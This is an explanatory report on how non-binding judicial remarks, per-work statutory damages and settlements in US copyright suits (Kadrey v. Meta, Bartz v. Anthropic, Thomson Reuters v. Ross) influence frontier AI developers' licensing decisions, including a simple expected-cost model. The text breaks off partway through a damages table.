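# How non-binding court opinions, damages risk and settlements shape what frontier AI developers do

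## How courts influence companies they have not ordered to do anything

A court judgment resolves a dispute between named parties. In the United States it may also bind lower courts that later face the same question, but it places no duty on a company outside the case. Companies still change what they do after lawsuits they are not part of, because they learn from them what a similar claim would cost. This applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all face suits from copyright owners whose books, articles or music were used as training data, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model on such works without permission is lawful.

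Lawsuits influence companies outside the case mainly through judges' remarks that were not needed to decide it, damages set per copyrighted work, and settlements that end a suit before any ruling.

### Whom a ruling binds

A federal lawsuit starts in a district court, usually before a single judge. That judge's decision binds only the parties, so another judge in the same court may decide the same question differently. The losing side can appeal to the federal appeals court for the region, which is called a circuit. The appeals court's ruling binds every district court in the circuit, but outside the circuit it is only persuasive authority, which other judges may follow or ignore.

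*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* was decided at both levels. Ross, a start-up, built an AI legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of a case's points of law) in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* describes this as the first US decision on fair use and AI training data. Bibas normally sits on an appeals court, but he was acting as a trial judge in Delaware, so his ruling bound only the two companies. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed it, and district courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must now follow the Third Circuit's decision.

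Few of the AI cases are in the Third Circuit. *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), a running list on the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, had 65 entries in December 2025. Three began in Delaware, 31 in the Northern District of California and 21 in the Southern District of New York. Lawyers still expected the Third Circuit's ruling to matter in California and New York. Before it came out, Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* predicted that a win for Thomson Reuters would "lend significant weight" to claims against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and speed up licensing. Nine days after the ruling, Madigan (2026) took a similar view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

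Judges outside the Third Circuit do not have to follow its opinion, however. Authors Alliance argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the panel got merger wrong, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A judge in San Francisco is free to agree. Chatbot developers can also point out that the panel treated the dispute as an ordinary one about a competing product, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

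Even an appeals court binds other courts only through its holding, the part of its reasoning that was necessary to decide the case. Everything else is dicta. In the Ross case, Judge Bibas noted that only non-generative AI was before him, meaning a tool that finds existing text and does not write new text. If he had also said how he would treat a chatbot, that passage would have been dicta. Judges do sometimes add such passages, as the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did in 2025 when he ruled for Meta and then described how other plaintiffs might win.

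### What a copyright plaintiff can bring to bear

Most of the AI suits turn on fair use, a defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act that permits some copying without a licence. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) calls it the central issue in dozens of cases. Judges weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", that is, whether it does something new with the work
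- the nature of the work, since creative writing gets stronger protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the copier took
- the effect of the use on the market for the work

The statute gives no formula for combining the fair use factors. Judge Bibas found that the nature of the headnotes and the amount taken favoured Ross, that purpose and market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, and that market effect mattered most. Another judge could weigh the same facts differently, so outcomes are hard to predict. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (February 2026) described an emerging consensus that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, and sharp disagreement among judges about most other questions.

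Before trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and data, which can hurt a defendant whatever the verdict. In the combined cases against OpenAI, a magistrate judge held in October 2025 that the company had waived attorney-client privilege over its reasons for deleting two sets of books taken from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated books.

A class action lets a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position, once a judge certifies the class. In July 2025, a judge certified a class of book authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the first certified class in an AI copyright case. Certification matters so much because of statutory damages. Plaintiffs normally have to prove how much they lost, but statutory damages instead give them a sum for each work, within a range set by the statute. A novelist whose book was one of many thousands in a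 training set probably could not show a single lost sale, but could still claim a sum for the book. A class multiplies that sum by the number of works its members own.

A settlement is a contract in which the defendant pays, the plaintiffs drop the claim, and no court decides who was right. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion. Class members who opt out keep their claims. The publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" series opted out and then, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026), sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several others in a single complaint.

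### The expected cost of a lawsuit

A simple model shows how events in one company's case reach another company's decisions. A company that might be sued compares the cost of changing its conduct, C, with what it expects to lose if it carries on. It has a reason to change if

C < p × A + L + D

where p is the probability of losing, A the likely award, L the legal costs and D the cost of delay and uncertainty while the case is pending.

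Suppose a developer could license a collection of books for $50 million. Its lawyers estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing a suit over unlicensed copying and a likely award of $300 million if it loses. Legal fees and delay would cost another $15 million, win or lose. The expected cost of copying is $45 million, so a developer choosing the cheaper option would copy the books.

Now a judge in an unrelated case remarks that copying of this kind will usually damage the market for books. The remark is dicta, and the court's decisions do not bind other courts, but the developer's lawyers raise their estimate of p to 20 per cent. The expected cost rises to $75 million, which makes the licence cheaper.

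Statutory damages affect the likely award, A. If the plaintiffs sue for a class that owns three times as many works, A rises from $300 million to $900 million. With the chance of losing still at 10 per cent, the expected cost is $105 million.

A settlement shows other developers what a company paid to end a claim, though it leaves the law of fair use unchanged. If a developer's lawyers have estimated a claim at $45 million and a rival pays $80 million to settle a comparable one, the developer, its insurers and its investors can compare that estimate with an actual payment.

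The model leaves out several factors. A start-up may be unable to survive a $900 million award, and will then pay more than the expected cost to remove the risk. For such a company, the range of possible awards and the likelihood of each one matter, and the average can mislead. Delay can also help or hurt a company. An award due in five years costs less in today's money, and the company can sell its product in the meantime, but a pending suit can make it harder to raise capital. A change of conduct also removes only future liability. A developer that buys licences from now on still faces claims over what it copied last year, so the saving to compare with C may be much smaller than the full expected loss.

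### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), an article about divorce, is the standard source in legal scholarship for the idea that courts have most of their influence outside the courtroom. It starts from the observation that probably fewer than 10 per cent of divorces involved a dispute that went before a judge. The other couples made their own arrangements, but they knew roughly what a court would order if they failed to agree, and that knowledge gave each spouse what Mnookin and Kornhauser call a bargaining endowment.

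Their example is a rule that gives every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal worse for them than going to court. But the rule is a starting point for bargaining, so the father can still get more time if he offers money that the mother values more than the days she gives up.

Real rules are vaguer than that, and the article's discussion of uncertain outcomes is closer to the AI cases. When the outcome is uncertain, attitudes to risk affect the bargain. A parent who dreads losing a coin flip for full custody will accept a guaranteed share of less than half. The party better able to bear the costs of the dispute also has an advantage, and bluffs and threats matter too. Mnookin and Kornhauser wrote that no existing theory of bargaining allowed anyone to predict confidently how a given rule would change outcomes.

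In the model, a defendant will pay no more than its expected loss including its own costs, and a plaintiff will accept no less than the expected award minus its own costs. In the example above, the developer will pay at most $45 million. If the authors would spend $10 million on the case, they will accept no less than $20 million, and any settlement between those figures leaves both sides better off than a trial. But if the authors think their chance of winning is 30 per cent, they will accept no less than $80 million, and no settlement is possible. Mnookin and Kornhauser report a suggestion that litigants typically overestimate their chances, which would push more disputes to trial. A judge's remark in another case can bring the two sides' estimates closer together, or move them further apart if each side reads it as good news.

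Outsiders can learn something about cost from the size of a settlement, but very little about whether the conduct was lawful. A payment of $30 million is equally consistent with a 10 per cent chance of losing $300 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $3 billion.

Mnookin and Kornhauser note that a divorcing spouse rarely expects to be in the same kind of case again, whereas insurers and other "repeat players" have a stake in the precedent. AI developers are more like the insurers. Anthropic, for example, is named in more than ten suits on the map dated 29 August 2026 in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026). It therefore has reason to pay extra to avoid a bad ruling, but also reason to hold out, because later plaintiffs can use a generous settlement as a guide to what to ask for. News publishers face the same choice from the other side, and CJR's *Lawsuit or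 License?* (2025) introduced a tracker of their lawsuits and licensing deals.

The extent of the law's influence on private negotiations is disputed even for divorce. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later interview study with a small sample of recently divorced people, treats the question as open and proposes that the effect depends on how people frame a claim, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information. Large AI companies employ lawyers to follow court dockets, so the effect is probably stronger on them than on divorcing couples. That is an inference, and the evidence for it has to come from what the companies did.

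### The cases so far

The number of US copyright suits against AI companies tripled in fourteen months. ChatGPT Is Eating the World counted 46 on 30 June 2025, 65 on 5 December, 90 on 10 March 2026 and 138 on 29 August 2026. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight more filings in November. The 138 overstates the live claims against developers because it includes settled and dismissed cases, suits that judges later merged with others, and suits against the pirate library Anna's Archive and the scraping company SerpApi. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* counted 107 suits worldwide in mid-February 2026 but only seven decisions on AI training. Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who has the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, has yet to issue one of the most closely watched decisions. *Friends of the Court Flock to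 the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 6 November 2026 he accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. His decision will not bind other courts.

Federal judges' opinions on AI cover more than copyright. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched GovInfo, the US government's official archive, on 25 April 2026 for opinions that mention artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They read the 727 results and kept the 559 in which AI was central to the dispute. They developed categories by hand on small batches, then had GPT-5 label the rest, and two people checked a random 50. Agreement on the topic of the case was high (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

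The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in the legal process itself, such as a litigant filing a brief written by a chatbot. Another 135 dealt with intellectual property, including patents and trade secrets as well as copyright, and 86 with consumer protection. Only 44 of the 342 opinions outside the legal-process group concerned generative AI, so the study is more informative about AI disputes in general than about frontier developers. Yu and Hutson's main conclusion is that judges handle AI almost entirely with laws that predate it, one case at a time, in a "piecemeal" form of governance. Which disputes are litigated depends on which harms existing statutes recognise.

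Yu and Hutson tested this against the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures involving AI. Failures and limitations of AI systems, including safety failures, made up 26 per cent of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. The opinions on intellectual property had almost no counterpart among the incidents. Part of their explanation is that a negligence claim usually requires an injury that has already happened, so a near miss produces no lawsuit. Plaintiffs also tend to sue over data collection and disclosures, where the statutes offer clearer claims or statutory damages, even when the harm they complain of arose later, from the use of the system. If they are right, courts will put more pressure on AI developers over training data than over dangerous behaviour by models.

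The study covers only written federal opinions, so it misses state courts and any dispute that ended in a settlement or licence before a judge wrote an opinion.

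## How remarks that bind no court change predictions and pleadings

Two judges of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in the same week of June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, but they disagreed about market harm, the factor most likely to decide later cases. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June, ruled for Meta but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases. That remark did not help the writers who had sued Meta, but it gave writers with claims against other developers a theory to plead and a description of the evidence they would need.

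### Which sentences decided *Kadrey v. Meta*

Thirteen authors, most of them fiction writers, sued Meta for downloading their books from shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated books) and training its Llama models on them. Both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling a judge can make without a trial when the evidence leaves no factual dispute for a jury to decide.

The reasoning that produced the result in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2025) is fairly short. Judge Chhabria found Meta's purpose highly transformative, because people use Llama to edit emails, translate or write code, whereas they read the authors' books for entertainment or education. Because the use was so transformative, the authors needed a decisive win on market effect. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce passages from their books and that Meta had deprived them of fees for training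 licences. But neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the books, and Chhabria held that copyright law does not reserve the market for training licences for authors. He saw more promise in market dilution, the theory that a model trained on works harms their market by flooding it with competing works, even if it copies none. But the authors had no meaningful evidence of dilution, so Meta won on market effect and won the case.

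Chhabria conceded that his conclusion on market harm might be in "significant tension with reality", but wrote that the authors' choice of arguments "dictated" it. Some press excerpts cut "dictated" to "dicta", which makes it look as if he had called the conclusion a side remark, when it was the holding. In a later order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he wrote that the law required him to treat the copying as fair use on the evidence the parties had given him.

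Other passages in Chhabria's opinion were unnecessary to the result. He opened with four pages on generative AI in general. He asked whether companies break the law when they train on protected works without permission, and wrote that "in most cases the answer will likely be yes". Near the end he predicted that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects "will often win". He acknowledged that the opening pages rested largely on his general understanding of the technology, and that courts have to decide cases on the parties' evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) identified the "most cases" remark as dicta on the day of the ruling.

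Chhabria's conclusion that dilution counts as market harm is harder to classify. Meta had argued that competition from AI-written books matters only if those books themselves infringe, and Chhabria rejected the argument at length. Pierre Leval, an appeals judge in New York whose fair use opinions Chhabria cites, proposed a test for dicta in his 2006 lecture *Judging Under the Constitution: Dicta About Dicta*. A proposition is dictum if the judge could have adopted its opposite without changing the judgment or the reasoning behind it. Had Chhabria agreed with Meta that dilution never counts, Meta would still have won, and more easily, so his acceptance of dilution is dictum on Leval's test. His rejection of the licensing theory belongs to the holding, because the authors might have won on market effect if their lost licensing fees had counted.

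### The evidence the authors lacked

Fair use is a defence, so Meta had to show that its copying did not threaten the market for the books. Its expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the plaintiffs' sales, at least in the period shortly afterwards. In reply, the plaintiffs pointed to part of an expert report that mentioned AI-written books "flooding Amazon". They had not raised market dilution in their complaint or their own motion for summary judgment. Chhabria had raised the idea himself. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), he asked repeatedly at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market.

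He then listed the questions that the authors' evidence left unanswered:

- Can Llama write such books? The fact that some other model has done so proves little about Meta's, and a developer can configure a model so that it does not produce book-length text.
- Do the AI-written books compete with these plaintiffs' books, such as Sarah Silverman's comic memoir or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence?
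- How many sales do they take, and is the number likely to grow?
- How much smaller would the threat be if developers could not copy the plaintiffs' books?

The question about a world without copying is probably the hardest to answer. Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. Suppose AI-written romance novels cut an author's sales from 10,000 copies to 7,000, and a model trained only on out-of-copyright books would have cut them to 7,500. The copying then accounts for 500 lost sales, and the other 2,500 would have been lost anyway. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books makes models noticeably better at long and creative writing, which would increase the losses due to copying, but a plaintiff has to measure that increase.

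The plaintiffs replied that the harm was obvious enough to infer, citing a case against the Internet Archive in which an appeals court had inferred harm to publishers without sales data. Chhabria answered that the Archive had let people download identical copies of the books for free, so the court only had to infer that some readers would choose a free copy over a paid one. The *Kadrey* plaintiffs needed a much longer series of inferences: that Llama can write competing books, that people will use it to do so, that readers will buy those books instead of human-written ones, that the plaintiffs' own books will be among those that lose sales, and that Llama writes meaningfully better competing books because of its copyrighted training data.

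Even so, he set a low bar for getting to trial, writing that "any evidence that a jury could use" to find for the authors on dilution would have sent the question of market effect to a jury.

### How later plaintiffs used the opinion

Meta had asked Chhabria to rule on the thirteen authors' own claims before deciding whether to certify a class, and he agreed. He said this approach may end a case early and spare the defendant the expense of class proceedings, but it leaves everyone else in the proposed class free to sue over the same conduct. Thousands of other authors could therefore bring the claim that the thirteen had lost, and use his list of missing evidence to prepare their cases.

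Publishers Weekly immediately recognized the opinion's value to future plaintiffs, titling its article *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. Mass Law Blog turned the opinion into a checklist, advising future plaintiffs to show that the defendant's model is able and likely to write whole books of the same kind as their own, that such books are on sale in large numbers, and that readers buy them instead of the originals.

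New complaints soon alleged market harm from AI output, which the *Kadrey* complaint had left out. In September 2025 the novelists Grady Hendrix and Jennifer Roberson sued Apple, alleging that its models' output competes with their books and dilutes the market for them. In November 2025 Entrepreneur Media, which publishes a business magazine and business guides, sued Meta, alleging that Llama's output competes with its publications. Chhabria's reasoning fits Entrepreneur's claim better than it would fit a claim over a memoir, because he expected dilution to be worst for works that readers choose for their information, such as news articles and gardening books, and for typical romance and spy novels. He expected it to be mild for memoirs and the works of famous novelists, which people buy because of who wrote them.

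A plaintiff can allege dilution at little expense, but the developer has to spend heavily to answer. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the facts in it are true, so at that stage the plaintiff needs only a plausible account of lost sales, not proof. If the claim survives, plaintiffs can use discovery to ask for records of what users generate and for the developer's own research on which books improved the model. Both sides also hire economists to estimate what sales would have been without the copying. In the previous section's cost model, a plausible dilution claim raises a developer's legal costs and its cost of delay even if the plaintiffs eventually lose.

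Developers can also find possible defences in the same opinion. Meta had trained Llama not to repeat passages from its training data, which defeated the claim that Llama reproduced the books. Chhabria commented that a developer could configure a model not to write book-length text. That might similarly help against a claim of market dilution, though few companies would want to sell a model that refuses to write anything long. He added that training for nonprofit purposes such as medical research might be fair use even if it diluted a market somewhat.

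The dilution remark's influence is easier to trace in complaints than in developers' conduct. Developers who bought licences after June 2025 were also reacting to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which arose from pirated copies rather than dilution.

### Judge Alsup's answer to the same argument

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court decided *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of print books, scanned them and threw the paper away. Alsup judged each use separately. He held that training Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair. Scanning the purchased books was also fair, on the narrower ground that each digital copy replaced one paper copy and stayed inside the company. Keeping pirated books in a permanent, general-purpose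 library was not fair use, and he sent that part of the claim to trial.

Alsup's order also contains dicta. He doubted that any defendant could justify downloading a pirated copy of a book it could have bought, even if it trained a model on the copy and deleted it immediately. But he wrote that he "need not decide this case on that rule", because Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them again. Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), a law firm's alert to its clients, labelled the doubt as dicta. In August 2025 Alsup (2025) refused Anthropic's request to pause the case and explained that he had applied a test proposed by the company's own lawyer, which asked whether a downloader kept the copy afterwards or had "dual purposes".

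Chhabria disagreed about this too. He considered Meta's downloading in light of its eventual purpose, training, and found the downloading transformative as well. A developer that downloaded pirated books, trained on them and deleted them would probably lose before Alsup and might win before Chhabria, although both judges sat in the same court.

On dilution, Alsup accepted for the sake of argument that training would produce an explosion of competing works, but ruled that the Copyright Act does not protect authors from that kind of competition. He wrote that the authors' complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would create more rivals. Chhabria accepted the legal theory but found no facts to support it. He called the comparison with schoolchildren inapt, because a child who learns to write is "not remotely like" a product that lets one person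 generate countless competing works in a fraction of the time. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* quoted Chhabria's reply in criticizing Alsup.

Alsup had assumed the authors' facts, so he had to answer the dilution argument on the law, and his answer directly supports his judgment. Chhabria could have left the legal question open. A judge who cared only about the difference between holdings and dicta would therefore give more weight to Alsup's view of dilution. Chhabria's opinion is more useful to a plaintiff's lawyer deciding what to plead, because one federal judge's detailed acceptance of a theory is enough to show that it is not frivolous.

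Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025), another law firm's note to clients, compared the rulings and stressed that each judge had decided on the facts before him. In both cases, users of the product received no substantial part of the plaintiffs' books. Alsup wrote that authors who could show infringing output "would have a different case".

### The authority of a ruling in a settled case

Anthropic settled *Bartz* before any appeals court reviewed the fair use ruling. In July 2026 a lawyer for the company said that the ruling "remains the law today". That is true in the limited sense that the settlement did not erase the ruling, no higher court has overturned it, and lawyers can cite it in other cases. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* summarises the ruling, including Alsup's refusal to recognise harm from competing works.

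But Alsup's order did not bind anyone outside the case, and Chhabria was free to disagree with it two days later. Alsup also issued it before he certified a class, so his ruling that training was fair use applied only to the named authors and their companies. Other authors could still argue the question, except on claims they gave up in the settlement.

Alsup's order is stronger as persuasive authority because he took the disputed facts about training in the authors' favour, even accepting that the models had memorised their books, and still found training fair. His reasoning therefore does not depend on a generous view of Anthropic's evidence. But no appeals judge has tested it. If Anthropic had gone to trial and lost, both sides might have appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in California, could have decided which judge was right about dilution. The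 settlement protected the ruling from being reversed in such an appeal, so Anthropic's lawyers can go on quoting it.

### What the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 has more authority than either California ruling, but it concerns a different kind of product. Ross hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant as answers. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they labelled "great" were most often those that Westlaw's editors had linked to the same headnote. Ross's software learned from these examples which passages answer which questions, a service that Westlaw's customers were already paying for.

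In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The panel held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". The evidence of substitution was unusually clear. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. By contrast, the *Kadrey* plaintiffs could not show that any reader had chosen a Llama-written book over one of theirs.

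Other developers have most reason to read closely what the panel said about training licences. In the ruling under appeal, Judge Bibas had counted two market harms, to Thomson Reuters' legal research business and to its ability to sell its data for AI training, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Thomson Reuters again relied on the emerging market for training data on appeal, according to Stevens & Lee. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported that the Third Circuit had ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That is much broader than the panel's own summary of its holding, which depends on direct competition and a similar purpose.

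If lost licence fees always counted against fair use, hardly any unlicensed copying would qualify, because a copyright owner can always say that the copier should have paid. Judges call this the circularity problem. Chhabria avoided it by refusing to count lost fees for a transformative use, and Alsup reached the same result by holding that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to the market for training licences. Their position may be compatible with the Third Circuit's. Ross's use closely resembled Westlaw's own, so a judge could count the lost fees there and still disregard them where the copier's purpose is very different. On that reading, whether lost fees count depends on the purpose of the copying, so a developer that persuades a judge that training is transformative also wins the argument over fees. Rightsholders would prefer a broader reading of the Third Circuit's position,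 under which each new licensing deal weakens the next defendant's claim to fair use.

The panel did not decide how any of this applies to a chatbot. Montgomery-Reeves noted, as Judge Bibas had, that Ross's AI was "not a generative AI". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court had made a point of saying so, and that copyright lawyers expected parties in pending AI cases to test the ruling's limits almost immediately. Alsup had already drawn the same distinction when the *Bartz* authors cited Judge Bibas's ruling against Ross. He answered that Ross had built a rival tool for finding court opinions, and that a tool that writes new legal text would be a closer comparison.

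Madigan thinks generative AI companies should worry anyway. The best support for this view may come from Chhabria, who observed in a footnote that training could be less transformative if a company designed its model to produce works that compete with the originals. A news summariser trained on newspapers would be much closer to Ross than a general-purpose model. Authors Alliance called the decision a disservice to fair use.

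Ross had tried to make the case about more than headnotes. In June its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that the ruling against Ross "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" and asked the judges to reverse it under their April 2026 decision in a dispute over the website UpCodes. By treating the appeal as an ordinary dispute between competitors, the panel could rule against Ross without deciding anything about the technology in general.

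### Official opinions and the wait for Judge Stein

In May 2025 the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, which also does not bind judges. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of market harm about six weeks before Chhabria did, though it acknowledged that the idea was new territory. It also said that unlicensed training should be harder to defend where a licence is available. Both California judges later rejected that view for training they considered transformative.

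In September 2026, the US government filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York litigation. Ross also pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI. According to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, Thomson Reuters told the judges that the statement did not support Ross's defence. The panel ruled for Thomson Reuters later that month. One decision in a case about headnotes is weak evidence of how much the government's view will count in a case about chatbots.

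A court is most likely to weigh these opinions against each other in New York. In the combined cases that include *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on summary judgment by early December 2026, a month after he accepted the 56 amicus briefs. He is free to follow Alsup, Chhabria or neither. He must follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, whose decisions on licence fees support both sides. In a 1994 case about Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit counted the publishers' lost licence fees as market harm. In 2006 it declined to count lost licence fees where the copying was transformative. So on this issue, too, much will depend on how Stein describes the purpose of training. The case also involves the kind of writing that Chhabria thought most exposed to dilution. If the newspapers have the sales evidence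 that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked, Stein may have to decide whether dilution counts at all, which Chhabria could have left undecided.

### How much a remark should change a prediction

In his lecture, Leval mainly warned that judges repeat earlier dicta as if they were settled law. A judge who writes a rule that does not affect the result has less reason to think through its consequences, and the parties have less reason to argue about it. The losing side gains little by attacking a remark that did not cause its defeat, and the winner has no reason to appeal. Meta, for example, could not ask an appeals court to strike out Chhabria's pages on dilution, because it had won.

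The warning applies more to the *Kadrey* opinion's predictions about which kinds of books will suffer than to its legal view of dilution. The parties argued over whether dilution legally counts. Meta and a group of law professors said it does not, and Chhabria answered them in detail. His predictions were tested much less. He drew them largely from his own understanding of the technology, and the only sales evidence in the case went against them.

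Leval also accepted that dicta can clarify a difficult subject and help lawyers predict what a court will do, provided that nobody mistakes them for holdings. Chhabria was careful on that point, writing that his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and failed to gather evidence for the right one. A developer might otherwise have read *Kadrey* as a second court's approval of training on pirated books. Instead, its lawyers knew from his remarks that at least one judge in the district with the most AI copyright cases would welcome a better-prepared claim.

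How far that should move a developer's estimate depends on two things: how likely the next judge is to accept dilution, and how likely the plaintiffs are to win if the judge does. Write q for the chance that the judge accepts the theory, a for the plaintiffs' chance of winning if so, and r for their chance otherwise. The overall probability of losing is then

p = q × a + (1 − q) × r

Suppose a developer's lawyers start with q at 20 per cent, a at 30 per cent and r at 5 per cent. Then p is 10 per cent, as in the previous section's example, where the likely award was $300 million and copying had an expected cost of $45 million, against $50 million for a licence. If Chhabria's remark persuades the lawyers that 40 per cent of judges would accept dilution, p rises to 15 per cent and the expected cost of copying rises to $60 million, which makes the licence cheaper.

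Alsup's opposite ruling might persuade the lawyers to leave q at 20 per cent. But Chhabria's list of missing evidence would still help plaintiffs prepare better cases. If that help alone raises a from 30 to 45 per cent, p becomes 13 per cent and the expected cost $54 million, which exceeds the price of the licence. These figures are invented, and plaintiffs may find the evidence harder to gather than the lawyers fear. The starting value of a would also be lower for a developer whose models write little that people would buy instead of a book.

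## Why damages counted per work make a small chance of losing expensive

Remarks like Judge Chhabria's mostly change p, a developer's chance of losing. The likely award, A, depends above all on how many works the developer copied, because owners can claim statutory damages for each one. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, leaving only a claim over millions of pirated copies. Two months later, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

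### What a court can award for each work

Section 504(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024) lets a copyright owner choose, at any time before final judgment, to take statutory damages instead of proving its actual losses and the infringer's profits. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, "as the court considers just". The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement, meaning that the infringer acted knowingly or recklessly. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to believe it was infringing.

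Courts award statutory damages per work infringed, however many copies the developer makes. A developer that copies a novel a thousand times during training owes one award for it, the same as if it had downloaded the novel once. All the parts of a compilation, such as the stories in an anthology, count as one work. Two companies that infringe together owe one award between them.

In 1976 Congress set statutory damages at $250 to $10,000 per work, or up to $50,000 for wilful infringement. It raised the amounts in 1988 and again in 1999, to their present level. Consumer prices have risen more than fivefold since 1976, so the amounts per work have fallen in real terms. The totals have grown because one company can now copy millions of works in a few days.

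Courts must waive statutory damages for employees of nonprofit libraries and schools who reasonably believed their copying was fair use. Commercial developers get no such waiver, and their belief matters only as evidence of their state of mind, which determines whether the ceiling is $30,000 or $150,000. Rulings in other companies' cases can therefore affect the likely award as well as the chance of losing. A developer sued over training can probably cite the two San Francisco rulings of June 2025 to show that its belief was reasonable, but plaintiffs can respond by quoting Chhabria's "most cases" remark.

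### Which works count

Most of the seven million pirated files that Anthropic downloaded were left out of the damages calculation, because only owners who registered in time can claim statutory damages. Section 411, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 4*, requires the owner of a US work to register it before suing. Section 412, in the same chapter, allows statutory damages and legal fees only if the owner registered before the infringement began or within three months of first publication.

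Suppose a developer downloaded two novels in June 2021. The author who registered hers when it came out in 2019 can claim up to $150,000 in statutory damages. The other author registered his in 2023, so he can recover only his actual losses and any of the developer's profits that he can trace to his book, which may come to little more than the price of a copy. Foreign authors can sue without registering, but they too need a timely registration to claim statutory damages.

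Judge Alsup built these conditions into the class he certified in his *Order on Class Certification* (2025). He also required each book to have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, so that the plaintiffs could match files to registrations. He allowed only one recovery for a book that Anthropic had downloaded from two libraries. The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the number of files.

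Before that list existed, estimates of Anthropic's exposure varied widely. Authors Alliance (2025) multiplied seven million books by $150,000 to get more than $1 trillion, and quoted the law professor Ed Lee's phrase "business-ending liability". The payments news site PYMNTS estimated tens of billions of dollars. The maximum based on the actual list was $72.4 billion, about a fourteenth of the largest estimate.

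### The arithmetic of *Bartz*

The table multiplies the 482,460 works by each per-work figure in the statute. The last column divides the $1.5 billion settlement by that total. The result is how likely the award would have to be for a company's expected loss to equal the settlement.

| Award per work | When it applies | Total | Chance at which the expected loss is $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
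| $200 | Lowest award for innocent infringement | $96 million | None: the total is smaller |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million | None: the total is smaller |
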